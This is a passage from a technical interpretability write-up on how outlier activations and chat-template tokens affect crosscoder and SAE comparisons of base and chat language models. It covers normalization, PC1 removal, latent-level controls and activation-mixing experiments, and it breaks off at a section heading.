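### Crosscoders trained on Pythia-1.4B

Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders on four pairs of inputs from Pythia-1.4B. The first pair was layer-12 activations and an exact copy. The second was the same, except that they doubled the PC1 component in the copy. The third paired layer 12 with layer 16, and the fourth paired layer 12 at training step 71,000 with layer 12 in the finished model. In every pair, both inputs came from the same tokens.

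Each crosscoder had 8,192 latents and trained on about three million tokens. The researchers trained three runs per condition and ranked latents by how much the reconstruction error rose without them. This differs from the SAE ranking, which measured damage to the language model's predictions. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run:

| Treatment | Identical inputs | PC1 doubled in one | Two layers | Two checkpoints |
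|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for both inputs | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Separate scales | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Random direction removed from each | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| PC1 removed from each | 91.3 | 83.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| PC1 of the joined inputs removed | 92.3 | 81.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Without PC1 removal, only 2–4% of the top latents recurred. Removing PC1 from each input raised this to 83–93%, but removing a random direction had no comparable effect. The instability appeared even when the two inputs were identical.

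Separate scaling did not help because it divides all of a model's activations by the same number. A token with 30 times the norm of another still has 30 times its norm afterwards. Kissane and colleagues' code, *crosscoder model diff replication*, scales the base and chat activations separately to the same average norm. This corrects a general difference in norm between the models, but the high-norm token in the 100-token example would still have 90% of the total squared norm.

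Removing PC1 from each input hardly changed recurrence across the whole dictionary, which was 60–73% in the standard crosscoders and 66–72% after the removal, so the instability was concentrated in the top latents. The error outside PC1 fell by 21–31%, compared with 1.6% for SAEs on the same model. It fell by 25% even for the pair of identical inputs, so differences between the inputs cannot be the main reason it fell more for crosscoders than for SAEs.

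### Did doubling PC1 create exclusive latents?

To test whether the crosscoder assigns latents to the wrong input, which a recurrence rate does not show, Delisle and Tan divided the length of each latent's decoder for the second input by the sum of its two decoder lengths. They counted a latent as exclusive to the second input if the result was above 0.9, which requires that decoder to be more than nine times as long as the other. Minder and colleagues require a fivefold difference for a chat-only latent.

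Doubling PC1 produced no exclusive latents with any sparsity method. This agrees with the limit on amplification, because a single latent can reconstruct PC1 in both inputs if its decoder for the second is twice as long as for the first. That latent would score about 0.67 on Delisle and Tan's scale, well below the cut-off.

The result is informative mainly for crosscoders with the L1 penalty that Lindsey and colleagues introduced. TopK crosscoders produced no exclusive latents for any of the four pairs, not even the pair of two different layers, so the absence of exclusive latents after doubling PC1 is little evidence about the effect of doubling. Crosscoders with a penalty that treats both decoders as one long vector also produced none for any pair.

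The penalty on the sum of the two decoder lengths produced exclusive latents in two other comparisons. Between layers 12 and 16, with about 63 active latents per token, 1.07% of latents were exclusive to layer 16 and 0.02% to layer 12. Between the earlier and final checkpoints, with about 73 active latents per token, 0.10% were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint and 0.02% to the final one. There were none with the same method for the identical inputs or for the doubled PC1.

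Under the L1 penalty, the crosscoder could have split the doubled component between a shared latent and an exclusive latent for the excess. It did not, which suggests that doubling a component does not readily cause such a split. However, these runs used only one random seed per penalty.

None of these experiments included a chat model or a chat template. Doubling PC1 also scaled that component by the same factor at every token, so its size in one input exactly determined its size in the other. A shared latent can reconstruct both inputs' components when their ratio is fixed, but it can't reconstruct an outlier that appears at BOS in both models and at a turn marker only in the chat model.

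Researchers could test this second case with the pair of identical inputs by adding a large vector along PC1 to one copy, only at a chosen token such as the period. Counting the exclusive latents with BatchTopK would show whether one relocated outlier produces a single exclusive latent or dozens. Those latents should disappear if researchers remove PC1 from both inputs, because nothing else distinguishes the two copies.

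## Normalization, filtering and removal of the dominant direction

Before training a dictionary, researchers can rescale the activations, exclude some tokens or remove a direction from the activations. In a comparison of a base model with its chat version, the correction should remove an outlier that only the chat model has at a turn marker, but keep the other information about the conversation at that token. Removing the first principal component (PC1) comes closest to doing this, but no published comparison of a base and a chat model appears to have used it.

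### One scale per model

The simplest correction multiplies all of a model's activations by one factor. For *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) use

$$x' = \frac{\sqrt d}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|}\; x$$

which sets the average norm to $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, set the mean squared norm to 1 instead. In both cases the aim is to let the same training settings work throughout, not to deal with outliers.

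Take a text of 100 tokens, of which one is a turn marker, and scale each model to an average norm of 100:

| | Base | Chat, all tokens 10% longer | Chat, with an outlier at the marker as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token before scaling | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Turn marker before scaling | 100 | 110 | 3,300 |
| Ordinary token after scaling | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Turn marker after scaling | 100 | 100 | 2,326 |

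Scaling removes the general increase, but the outlier is still 30 times as long as an ordinary token. The outlier also inflates the chat model's average, so scaling takes the ordinary tokens from 10% too long to 22% too short. Scaling by the mean squared norm instead would leave them 68% too short.

In these units, a latent that both models use equally on ordinary tokens would have a relative norm difference of about 0.39, just outside the shared range. Converting the decoders back to the original units before computing the score avoids this error. Scaling by the median norm also avoids it, because one outlier in a hundred hardly affects the median.

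### Rescaling each token

Unit-norm preprocessing gives every token the same length:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\|x - \mu\|}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. The norm is stored and multiplied back into the output afterwards. Coordinate normalization works on the entries of a single token, subtracting their mean $m$ and dividing by their standard deviation $s$:

$$x'_i = \frac{x_i - m}{s}$$

*ScopeSAE* (2026) uses this version to train one SAE on activations from different layers, whose sizes vary widely.

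Both methods stop a token with a large norm from dominating the loss, but the outlier remains the largest part of that token's activation. Suppose a turn marker has an outlier of size 3,000 and ordinary content of size 100 at right angles to it. After unit-norm scaling, the outlier has size about 1 and the content about 0.03. A dictionary that reconstructed only the outlier would leave just 0.1% of the token's squared norm unexplained. If the base model has no outlier there, the two normalized activations still point in different directions, so the crosscoder still needs a chat-only latent for the outlier.

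Scaling each token's activation can also create false differences between the models. Suppose a concept has size 50 at this marker in both models, but the activation has norm 100 in the base model and 3,000 in the chat model. After scaling, the concept has size 0.5 in the base model and 0.017 in the chat model. A latent that fires only at this marker would then have a relative norm difference of about 0.02 and be classified as base-only. Because the scaling factor varies between tokens, no single rescaling of the decoders can correct this error for a latent that fires in many places.

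### Leaving tokens out

A norm cut-off keeps an activation for training only if

$$\|x - \mu\| \le c \cdot \mathrm{median}\,\|x - \mu\|$$

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that the Qwen Team dropped activations with extremely large norms when training its SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but gives no cut-off. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median on Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, each cut-off removed about 0.8% of activations. Their texts were up to 128 tokens long, so this is roughly one token per text, as expected if only the first token is an outlier. At layer 30, the two lower cut-offs still removed 0.8%, but the highest removed almost nothing.

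The alternative is to exclude a fixed list of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues leave out activations at BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens, and He and colleagues leave out activations at the tokens that begin and end a text. The language model still reads these tokens, so its activations at other tokens stay the same.

To see how well such choices work in released dictionaries, Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained fraction of variance outside PC1 by the unexplained fraction overall. A ratio near 1 means that PC1 hardly distorts the overall figure. The table gives the median for each release:

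| Release | Model | Preprocessing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Start, end and padding tokens left out | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's SAEs | GPT-2 | Coordinate normalization | 1.03 |
| Qwen Scope | Qwen3-8B | Large norms dropped | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Start, end and padding tokens left out | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | Start, end and padding tokens left out | 2.1 |

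Two of these figures depend on how one measures the error. Qwen Scope's ratio is 98.8 when the large-norm tokens are included. The ratio for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries is 1.03 in normalized units but 10.9 in the original units.

Leaving out special tokens does not always remove the dominant direction. In Gemma 3 1B, the ratio of 2.1 means that PC1 still holds about half of the variance at ordinary tokens, if the dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly. In Gemma Scope, some middle layers have ratios above the median, including 1.25 at layer 12 of the 2B model (a PC1 share of about 20%) and 1.56 at layer 21 of the 9B model (about 36%).

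### What filtering costs a chat comparison

Lieberum and colleagues also trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They took ordinary documents and put the chat template's user prefix before each one and its model prefix after it. They trained on every position except those in the user prefix, because its tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

This is the closest thing to a published statement that turn markers are outliers in a Gemma chat model, but the paper cites earlier work for it and gives no figures for individual tokens. If the prefix includes BOS, BOS alone could account for the large norms.

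BOS and the three template tokens before the first message never change, so each has one constant activation per model. A crosscoder might need chat-only latents to reconstruct these constants, and these latents could not carry any information about the user's message. Leaving out the four tokens would remove the constants without losing any information about the conversation. Researchers should still keep the tokens for testing whether a latent also fires before the message.

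Leaving out all template tokens discards far more information. The roughly 54 chat-only latents that fire mostly on template tokens would lose more than half of their activations. Retraining without these tokens might recover some of the concepts from ordinary words. But if few chat-only latents remained, nobody could tell whether the missing ones had represented outliers, which are the confound, or real chat features such as refusals.

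A norm cut-off that removes a turn marker also discards the ordinary content of its activation. With a crosscoder, the filter must remove a token from both models if its norm exceeds the limit in either. The list of removed tokens is useful evidence about what causes the template latents. If a cut-off of ten times the median norm removed BOS but no template token in either model, outliers of that size could not be the direct cause.

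### Whitening and PC1 removal

Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens. With the principal components in the columns of $V$ and their variances $\lambda_i$, Delisle and Tan use

$$x' = (x - \mu)\, V\, \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \epsilon}}\right), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}\lambda_1$$

A component whose variance is well above $\epsilon$ ends up with variance close to 1. The constant $\epsilon$ keeps components with very small variance from being amplified into noise.

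In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.9% of the variance, so the other 3,583 components have an average variance about 300 times smaller than $\epsilon$. Whitening therefore multiplies nearly all of them by the same factor. It mainly shrinks PC1 about a hundredfold relative to the other components, which makes it a softer form of PC1 removal.

Whitening each model's activations separately can hide the differences a crosscoder is meant to find. If activations along a direction follow the same pattern in both models but are five times as large in the chat model, full whitening makes them equally large. Researchers would have to convert the decoders back to the original units before comparing their lengths, or whiten both models with the same transformation.

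PC1 removal subtracts one direction before training and adds it back to the output. It is the only one of these corrections that can remove an outlier from a token's activation without rescaling the rest.

The removed component, PC1, seems to contain little information about a text's meaning. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to identify sentiment, news topic and emotion from Gemma 2 2B's activations. Average accuracy was 86.0% both with and without PC1. PC1 alone gave 39.7%, compared with about 48% for 20 randomly chosen latents.

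Replacing the PC1 component inside the model with its overall average raised Gemma's prediction loss from 3.004 to 3.188, but replacing it with the average for the token's position raised the loss only to 3.007. The part of PC1 that matters for Gemma's predictions therefore depends mostly on position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, probably because Qwen's outliers are not confined to fixed positions.

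A chat model might have an outlier at a turn marker that points in a different direction from the one at BOS. If the two were equally large and at right angles, and the marker occurred twice for every BOS, PC1 would align with the marker's outlier, and removing it would leave the BOS outlier in place. Researchers should therefore compute the principal components on conversations and look at more than the first. Removing several may do little harm. In Pythia-160M, top-50 recurrence rose from 4% to 86% after removing one component and stayed between 74% and 90% after removing 2 to 50.

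Removing PC1 can also hide a real difference between the models, since chat tuning may have changed that component. Recording the component's size at each template token in both models would show whether an outlier had grown or appeared.

An existing crosscoder can be checked without retraining by applying a filter that Delisle and Tan used on SAE latents. They excluded a latent from their importance ranking if the squared cosine between its direction and PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 1.6% of latents in Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, we would expect the filter to exclude about two of the 134 chat-only latents. If it excluded dozens, and most of them fired on template tokens, that would be strong evidence for an outlier.

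### Measured effects on reconstruction

Delisle and Tan compared the corrections on four base models, with three SAEs per method. The table gives the fraction of variance outside PC1 that each SAE left unexplained, measured in the original units on all tokens. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
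| Unit norm | 0.138 | 0.222 | – | – |
| Coordinate normalization | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Training with a norm cut-off | 76.9 | 1.85 | 253 | 24.3 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| PC1 removal | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.195 |

Standard SAEs could use 64 active latents per token. The SAEs with PC1 removed could use 63, so that the separately stored PC1 value brought the total to 64. The SAEs with unit norm or coordinate normalization could use 64 active latents plus one or two stored values.

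In Qwen, PC1 removal and whitening reduced the error by more than a third, but coordinate normalization increased it by almost half. This is probably because normalization makes the ordinary content of an outlier token very small during training, so the SAE learns to reconstruct that content poorly, and undoing the normalization multiplies the error by the token's large norm. The language model's prediction loss followed the same pattern. When the SAE's output replaced the original activation, the loss was 2.50 for the standard SAE, 2.66 with coordinate normalization and 2.47 with either PC1 removal or whitening.

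Whitening multiplied the total error in Qwen by 2.4, which the table does not show. This happened because errors along PC1 count for little during training and grow when the transformation is reversed.

The SAEs trained with a cut-off fail badly on the tokens left out of their training. A value above 1 means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the mean activation. These SAEs' encoders were not trained to ignore the outlier direction, so many latents probably fire very strongly when it appears. In Gemma, inserting the reconstructions raised the prediction loss to 3.77, compared with 3.04 for the standard SAE.

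On tokens below the cut-off, filtering lowered Gemma's error slightly, from 0.198 to 0.195, but raised Qwen's from 0.278 to 0.343. Anyone who trains a dictionary on filtered activations should apply the same filter when using it. Otherwise, a turn marker excluded from training could seem to activate many latents.

For Gemma 2 2B, all the corrections except the cut-off gave nearly the same error as the standard SAE. PC1 removal made the most important latents slightly harder to describe. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to predict where the latent fires. The average score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.80 to 0.76, and from 0.79 to 0.75 when the two models swapped roles.

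### Dictionaries trained on the difference

Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE on the chat activation minus the base activation instead of correcting each model's activations. The subtraction cancels an outlier that is identical in both models, but a small mismatch can leave a large remainder. If the outlier has norm 3,000 in the base model and 3,300 in the chat model, with the same direction, the difference has norm 300, three times that of an ordinary activation in the earlier example. If both norms are 3,000 but the directions differ by 5 degrees, the difference has a norm of about 260, even though the cosine similarity is 0.996.

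A difference SAE is more sensitive to small changes in an outlier than a crosscoder, which can reconstruct a 10% increase with one shared latent. Latent Scaling would still correctly show that the difference SAE's latent for this increase is not chat-only. If the latent fires with strength 300 along the outlier, the base activation contains 10 times that amount and the chat activation 11 times, which gives a ratio of 0.91. Dumas and colleagues count latents as chat-only at 0.3 or below.

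If an outlier exists only in the chat model, the full 3,000 remains in the difference. The ratio is then 0, so the latent counts as chat-only, as it would in a crosscoder. Training on the difference therefore does not solve the problem for a turn marker that has such an outlier.

The behavioural results do not rule this out either. Dumas and colleagues added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how much this closed the gap between the output from the base activation alone and the chat model's own output. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder's closed 60%. When they instead added the part of the difference that each dictionary failed to reconstruct, it closed 30% of the gap for the difference SAE and 60% for the crosscoder.

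But restoring an outlier could by itself close part of the gap, because the chat model's later layers may depend on it.

Dumas and colleagues separately looked for latents of a base-model SAE that fire more strongly in the chat model. They found nothing interpretable for Gemma 2 2B, and they list interference from template tokens as one possible reason.

Averaging differences over many texts raises the same problem at early positions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averages over 10,000 texts, separately for each of the first five positions, including position 0, where BOS usually stands. Separate averages keep a large difference at BOS out of the other four. However, the study scores each position on how well its difference reveals the training subject and uses the highest score, so BOS can still determine the result. The researchers left one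 model out of this analysis because the words they read from its BOS activations inflated the scores.

They steered a model with an average difference by searching for the largest multiple that still produced coherent text. The search compensates for any fixed rescaling, so the choice of reference norm should matter little. It would matter for a method that scales the difference to the average activation norm without a search. If BOS has norm 3,000 and the next four tokens each have norm 100, the average over the five positions is 680, almost seven times the norm of an ordinary token.

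## Comparisons that hold the token and its position fixed

Every Gemma conversation contains the same template tokens, so researchers can change only the user's message and check whether a latent's activation at those tokens changes. Massive activations have almost the same size whatever the text, so a latent that only reconstructs one should fire about equally in every conversation. Latent 4622 has 93% of its activations on template tokens, yet it fires strongly when the user asks for a long answer and not at all when the user asks for a single sentence. This is the main argument against the view that such latents only reconstruct massive activations, but the evidence covers only a few of the latents that fire mostly on template tokens.

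### Why a mechanical latent should be nearly constant

Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B over 100 texts. It averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0, or 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B the standard deviation was 1.1% of the average.

Shi and colleagues also found near-constant vectors in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, so this constancy does not require a fixed first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues liken these vectors to model parameters.

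A latent's strength at a token depends only on the two models' activations there. If a latent responds only to an outlier of size $m$, its strength while it fires is

$$f = w\,m + b$$

where $w$ measures how well the encoder aligns with the outlier and $b$ is a constant. With $b = 0$, a 5.5% variation in the outlier produces a 5.5% variation in the latent.

A large negative $b$ can magnify the relative variation. If $w\,m$ averages 1,000 and $b$ is −900, the latent's strength averages 100 with a standard deviation of 55. But these changes would depend on the user's request only if the outlier's size did, so testing many messages of each kind would expose them.

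An outlier can also appear in some texts and not in others. In LLaMA2-70B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations on numbers such as "2" only in certain contexts, including dates and years. A latent for such an outlier would either be inactive or activate at a nearly constant strength. Intermediate strengths are therefore better evidence against a mechanical cause than a contrast between on and off.

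### Latent 4622 and the length of a recipe

Minder and colleagues tested latent 4622 on four requests for an apple cake recipe:

| Recipe requested | Highest strength in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Detailed | 82.2 |
| Lengthy | 80.6 |
| Super short | 19.9 |
| One sentence | 0 |

Each prompt ends just before the reply and contains the same eight template tokens, three before the message and five after it. If the latent reconstructed a constant outlier at any of these tokens, it would have fired there in all four prompts. An outlier that appears in only some prompts doesn't fit well either, because 19.9 is neither zero nor close to 80.

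The first two prompts have nine words and the last two have ten, so the template tokens after the message probably come one position later in the shorter-recipe requests. This could matter because the dominant direction in Gemma 2 2B's activations depends mostly on position. But the last two requests have the same number of words, and the latent fires on only one of them.

If the reported maximum of zero covers the whole one-sentence prompt, the latent is also inactive on that prompt's opening tokens. All four prompts are identical up to "Give me a", and later words cannot affect earlier activations, so the latent must be inactive on those tokens in the other three prompts too. BOS and the three template tokens before the message therefore cannot contribute to the latent's template share in conversations that open this way, as expected if the latent stores information about the message.

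The figures are maxima over a whole prompt rather than activations at one chosen token, so the 82.2 could in principle fall on the word "detailed", although the latent's high template share makes this unlikely. The zero doesn't have this problem because it applies to every token in the prompt. But the crosscoder sets activations below a fixed threshold to zero, so the latent may still respond weakly to the one-sentence request.

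### How large a constant part could be

The same reasoning limits the constant part of any latent. Suppose latent $j$ fires with strength $c_j$ or more at some template token in every conversation. Its maximum in each prompt must then be at least $c_j$, so

$$c_j \le \min_{\text{prompts}}\; \max_{\text{tokens}}\; f_j$$

The table applies this limit to eight latents for which Minder and colleagues report strengths on contrasting prompts. The last column gives the limit as a percentage of the highest strength.

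| Latent | Template share | Prompts compared | Highest | Lowest | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4622 | 93.3% | Four recipe requests | 82.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 24613 | 54.3% | Four sensitive messages | 77.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 10925 | 49.7% | Summarize or critique a text | 100.6 | 16.7 | 17% |
| 7736 | 48.0% | Four sensitive messages | 64.9 | 42.2 | 65% |
| 6583 | 38.7% | Today's gold price, or what determines it | 52.4 | 0 | 0% |
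| 20384 | 32.3% | Four sensitive messages | 53.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2138 | 27.5% | When Gemma was scared, or when people are | 57.1 | 15.7 | 28% |
| 70149 | 27.0% | Four sensitive messages | 75.8 | 0 | 0% |

Five of the eight have a limit of zero, so they do not fire constantly at any of the eight template tokens. They also cannot help reconstruct a constant outlier at those tokens, because the dictionary has to reconstruct such an outlier in every conversation.

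Some of these pairs control length better than the recipe requests do. The two questions about gold have six words each and end with the same four words, and the two questions about fear have four words each. The prompts for latent 10925 differ only in their first word. About 80 words follow it, so the words just before the closing template tokens are the same in both prompts.

Latent 7736 is the least certain case. It fires on all four sensitive messages: a question about building a bomb, one about whether sex should hurt, one about why men are evil, and a statement of dislike for French people. This fits its description, "generally sensitive content", but a latent with a large constant part would also fire on all four. Testing it on a harmless message of the same length would distinguish the two explanations.

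### Latent 38009 after a refusal

Minder and colleagues show latent 38009, the refusal latent with a template share of 96.6%, in two conversations. In the first, the model declines to insult Swiss people, and the latent's activation reaches 44.8. In the second, the user asks where Paris is, the model replies "I'm sorry I can't answer this!", and the activation reaches 29.1.

The second conversation suggests that the latent responds to the refusal itself, since the question is harmless. But there is no example with an ordinary answer, so the latent might also fire at the end of every reply, and an outlier at those template tokens could then explain its activation. The difference between 44.8 and 29.1 is much larger than the usual variation in a massive activation, but the first reply has 23 words and the second has six, so position differs too.

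A simple control would keep the question about Paris and replace the refusal with "Paris is the capital of France!", which also has six words. If the latent did not fire on the template tokens after that answer, it would be as clear a case as 4622. If it fired at about 29 again, the description would be wrong.

### What these examples leave open

These are selected examples. The 15 interpretable latents include only five of the roughly 54 that fire mostly on template tokens, so the paper has no such prompts for about 49 of them. The results for latent 4622 do not show whether those latents are constant. Some latents could store information about the request while others at the same token reconstruct an outlier.

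The number of prompts is also small. If latent 4622 responded to the four recipe requests at random, the two requests for long answers would still get the two strongest responses one time in six. Other latents show similar contrasts, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole set, but selection prevents a proper estimate of how often chance would produce such a set.

The eight latents in the table were also tested only on prompts that end before the reply. A latent could be inactive on the one-sentence request and still fire at the end_of_turn token after every reply. Ruling this out would require testing the latents on complete conversations.

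### A crosscoder trained without the template

If template tokens produce many chat-only latents, a crosscoder trained without them should have fewer. Two L1 crosscoders trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version fit this prediction. The one that Kissane and colleagues trained in 2024 with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels has 265 chat-only latents among 16,384 (1.6%), while the one that Minder and colleagues trained with Gemma's template has 3,176 among 73,728 (4.3%).

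But the second dictionary is also 4.5 times as large, so the comparison covers only two of the four combinations needed to separate the two causes:

| | 16,384 latents | 73,728 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain labels | 265 | Not trained |
| Gemma's template | Not trained | 3,176 |

If the number of chat-only latents grew in proportion to dictionary size, the larger dictionary would have about 1,190 without the template, and the other 1,980 or so would need another explanation. But nobody has shown that the number grows in proportion, and it could grow faster because a larger dictionary has room for latents for rarer differences between the models.

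The increase in base-only latents is a reason to doubt that the template is the main cause. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder has 98 of them, and the larger crosscoder has 1,437, or 14.7 times as many. The larger crosscoder has only 12 times as many chat-only latents. If the template mainly added new concepts or outliers in the chat model, the number of chat-only latents should have increased by a larger factor than the number of base-only latents. The template could still have contributed through Latent Decoupling, which adds latents of both kinds.

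Both totals include latents that are not really chat-specific. About two thirds of the 3,176 are false attributions. When Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to the smaller crosscoder, 17.7% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents. Many also had high error ratios, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. It would be more informative to compare how many latents pass the full test in each crosscoder.

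The training data differed in other ways. Kissane and colleagues used 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chat logs, while Minder and colleagues used 200 million. Kissane and colleagues placed BOS at the start of every sequence but left its activations out of training. They explained that BOS typically has an outlier norm, which might destabilize training or waste the crosscoder's capacity. They describe no similar filter for other tokens, although their code scales each model's activations to the same average norm. Minder and colleagues do not state how they handled BOS, so BOS could account for part of the difference.

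Sparsity can change the count even when all else is equal. Delisle and Tan trained same-sized L1 crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B with three penalty strengths. The share of latents exclusive to layer 16 was 20.8% with about 2,700 active latents per token, 7.1% with about 620, and 1.1% with about 63. A fair test of the template would therefore require training crosscoders for all four combinations with the same data, BOS handling and number of active latents.

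Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder also contains a latent that is specific to the chat model and seems to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply begins. At least one such latent therefore fires at that boundary even without Gemma's special markers. The researchers inspected a handful of latents, so this example does not show how common such latents are.

### Running both models on the same templated text

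A full control would start with complete conversations in Gemma's format, each with one question and one reply. Both models would process the same text, so every token and its position would match between them. All questions would have the same number of tokens, and so would all replies, so each of the ten template tokens would occupy the same position in every conversation.

At each template position $s$, researchers can compare the models without a dictionary. Let $\Delta_s(x)$ be the chat activation minus the base activation in conversation $x$, and $\mu_s$ its average over conversations. Then

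$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta_s\|^2 = \|\mu_s\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta_s - \mu_s\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the constant difference between the models, and the second is the part that varies with the conversation. If the constant part has norm 3,000 and the varying part has a typical norm of 100, the constant part accounts for 99.9% of the total. With norms of 60 and 80, it accounts for 36%. At BOS and the three template tokens before the message, the constant part accounts for 100%, because nothing before those tokens varies.

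A large constant part could come from an outlier, from markers that the base model never learned, or from a lasting effect of chat tuning. To identify an outlier, researchers would also need the norm and largest entries of each model's activation at that position. Repeating the run with ordinary text in place of the markers, as in the Llama token substitution, would help test whether unfamiliar markers are the cause.

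Researchers could also subtract each model's average activation at each template position and train a new crosscoder on the result. This would remove any constant outlier at those tokens, whatever its direction, and keep the information that varies with the message. Latents that disappeared would have depended on the constant part.

### Firing rates at each template position

The next step uses the existing crosscoder. For latent $j$ and template position $s$, the firing rate over $N$ conversations is

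$$p_{js} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : f_j(x_s) > 0\}$$

where $x_s$ is the text up to and including that position. The average strength and its standard deviation should accompany the rate. A latent that fires in every conversation with a variation of a few percent behaves like a massive activation. One that fires at the same position after 20% of messages, or with widely varying strength, does not.

These figures are much more informative than a single template share. Two latents can both have a share of 90% even if one fires at every start_of_turn and the other fires only before replies to harmful requests. Separate rates would also reveal latents that are constant at one position and depend on content at another.

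BOS needs its own row in the results, which should give the number of template latents both with and without it.

This part would require little computation. Minder and colleagues have released their crosscoders and code, and collecting their training activations took about eight hours per model on one H100 processor. At that speed, 10,000 conversations of 200 tokens would take about five minutes per model. The test could cover all 134 chat-only latents, which would avoid relying on selected examples.

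### Matched delimiters and shuffled messages

Constant firing would not show whether a large norm or an attention sink causes it. Researchers could match each template token with periods, commas and newlines in the messages that have similar norms in both models and receive similar attention from later tokens. If norm and attention explain why chat-only latents fire on template tokens, those latents should fire about as often on the matched delimiters.

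A control token must match the special token's activation norm in both models, because an outlier that both models share does not require a chat-only latent. For example, a period with norm 3,000 in both models would be a poor control for a turn marker with norm 100 in the base model and 3,000 in the chat model.

Suitable matches may not exist, because ordinary delimiters don't seem to be strong outliers in Gemma 2 2B's base model. If a turn marker is a strong outlier in the chat model, its norm could fall outside the range of every period and comma. Reporting this lack of overlap would still be useful because it would show that the marker is unusual.

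Shuffling the words of each message tests whether a latent depends on the message's meaning. The template, message length and vocabulary stay the same, but most of the meaning is lost. A latent for a constant outlier should activate as strongly as before, while the activation of a latent that depends on what the request means should change.

Some content-dependent latents would stay active after this shuffle. For example, latent 4622 might still respond to the word "detailed" in a scrambled request. Replacing each message with another of the same length would test for this, because it changes the words as well as their order. Shuffled text may also activate latents that the original text did not, such as the one for requests with missing information, so new activity after shuffling would not be evidence of an outlier.

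### Studies that cover part of the design

A brief search found no study that ran this full design on a base model and its chat version, and none that compared template tokens with matched delimiters. Minder and colleagues did part of it by using contrasting prompts that keep the template fixed and vary the message, but they did this only for selected latents and did not report strengths for each template position.

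Both inputs to Delisle and Tan's crosscoders come from the same tokens at the same positions. Doubling PC1 in one input produced no exclusive latents, even at the weakest L1 penalty. At that same penalty, more than a fifth of latents were exclusive when the crosscoder compared two layers. But these experiments used neither a chat model nor a template.

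## Replacing activations at template tokens

Contrasting prompts show when a latent fires, but not whether the chat model uses the information the latent represents. In a causal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the chat model's later layers received the base model's activations everywhere except at template tokens. Keeping the chat activations at those few tokens removed about half of the difference in predictions at the start of the reply. The experiment used no dictionary, so the way a crosscoder learns cannot explain the result. Outliers could still explain it, because each chat activation contains any outlier at that token as well as any information about the conversation.

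### Mixing the two models' activations

The experiment comes from *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the crosscoder study. Both models read the same conversation up to layer 13, where the crosscoders were trained. The researchers then ran the chat model's remaining 12 layers on a mixture of the two models' activations:

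$$h^{\text{template}}(x) = \begin{cases} h^{\text{chat}}(x) & \text{if the last token of } x \text{ is a template token} \\ h^{\text{base}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They compared the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. If $q(v)$ is the probability that the mixed run gives to $v$ as the next token and $p(v)$ is the chat model's probability, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

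$$D = \sum_v q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical, and grows most when the mixed run assigns a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the chat model. Suppose the chat model assigns one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The divergence is about 1.03 if the mixed run assigns them 30% and 70%, and about 0.51 if it assigns them 50% each.

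The test used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and replies written by the chat model. The replies were the same in every run, so an early difference in predictions could not change the text that followed.

Minder and colleagues excluded the first token of each reply from the scores. A transformer predicts each token from its activation at the previous token, and the first reply token comes after the newline that follows "model". The template replacement puts the true chat activation at that newline, which would give the template replacement an unfair advantage in predicting the first reply token. The exclusion also implies that the newline counts as a template token.

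From the second token of the reply onwards, the model makes its predictions at ordinary reply tokens, which keep their base activations. The chat activations at template tokens can affect those predictions only through attention in the last 12 layers.

### How much of the difference disappears

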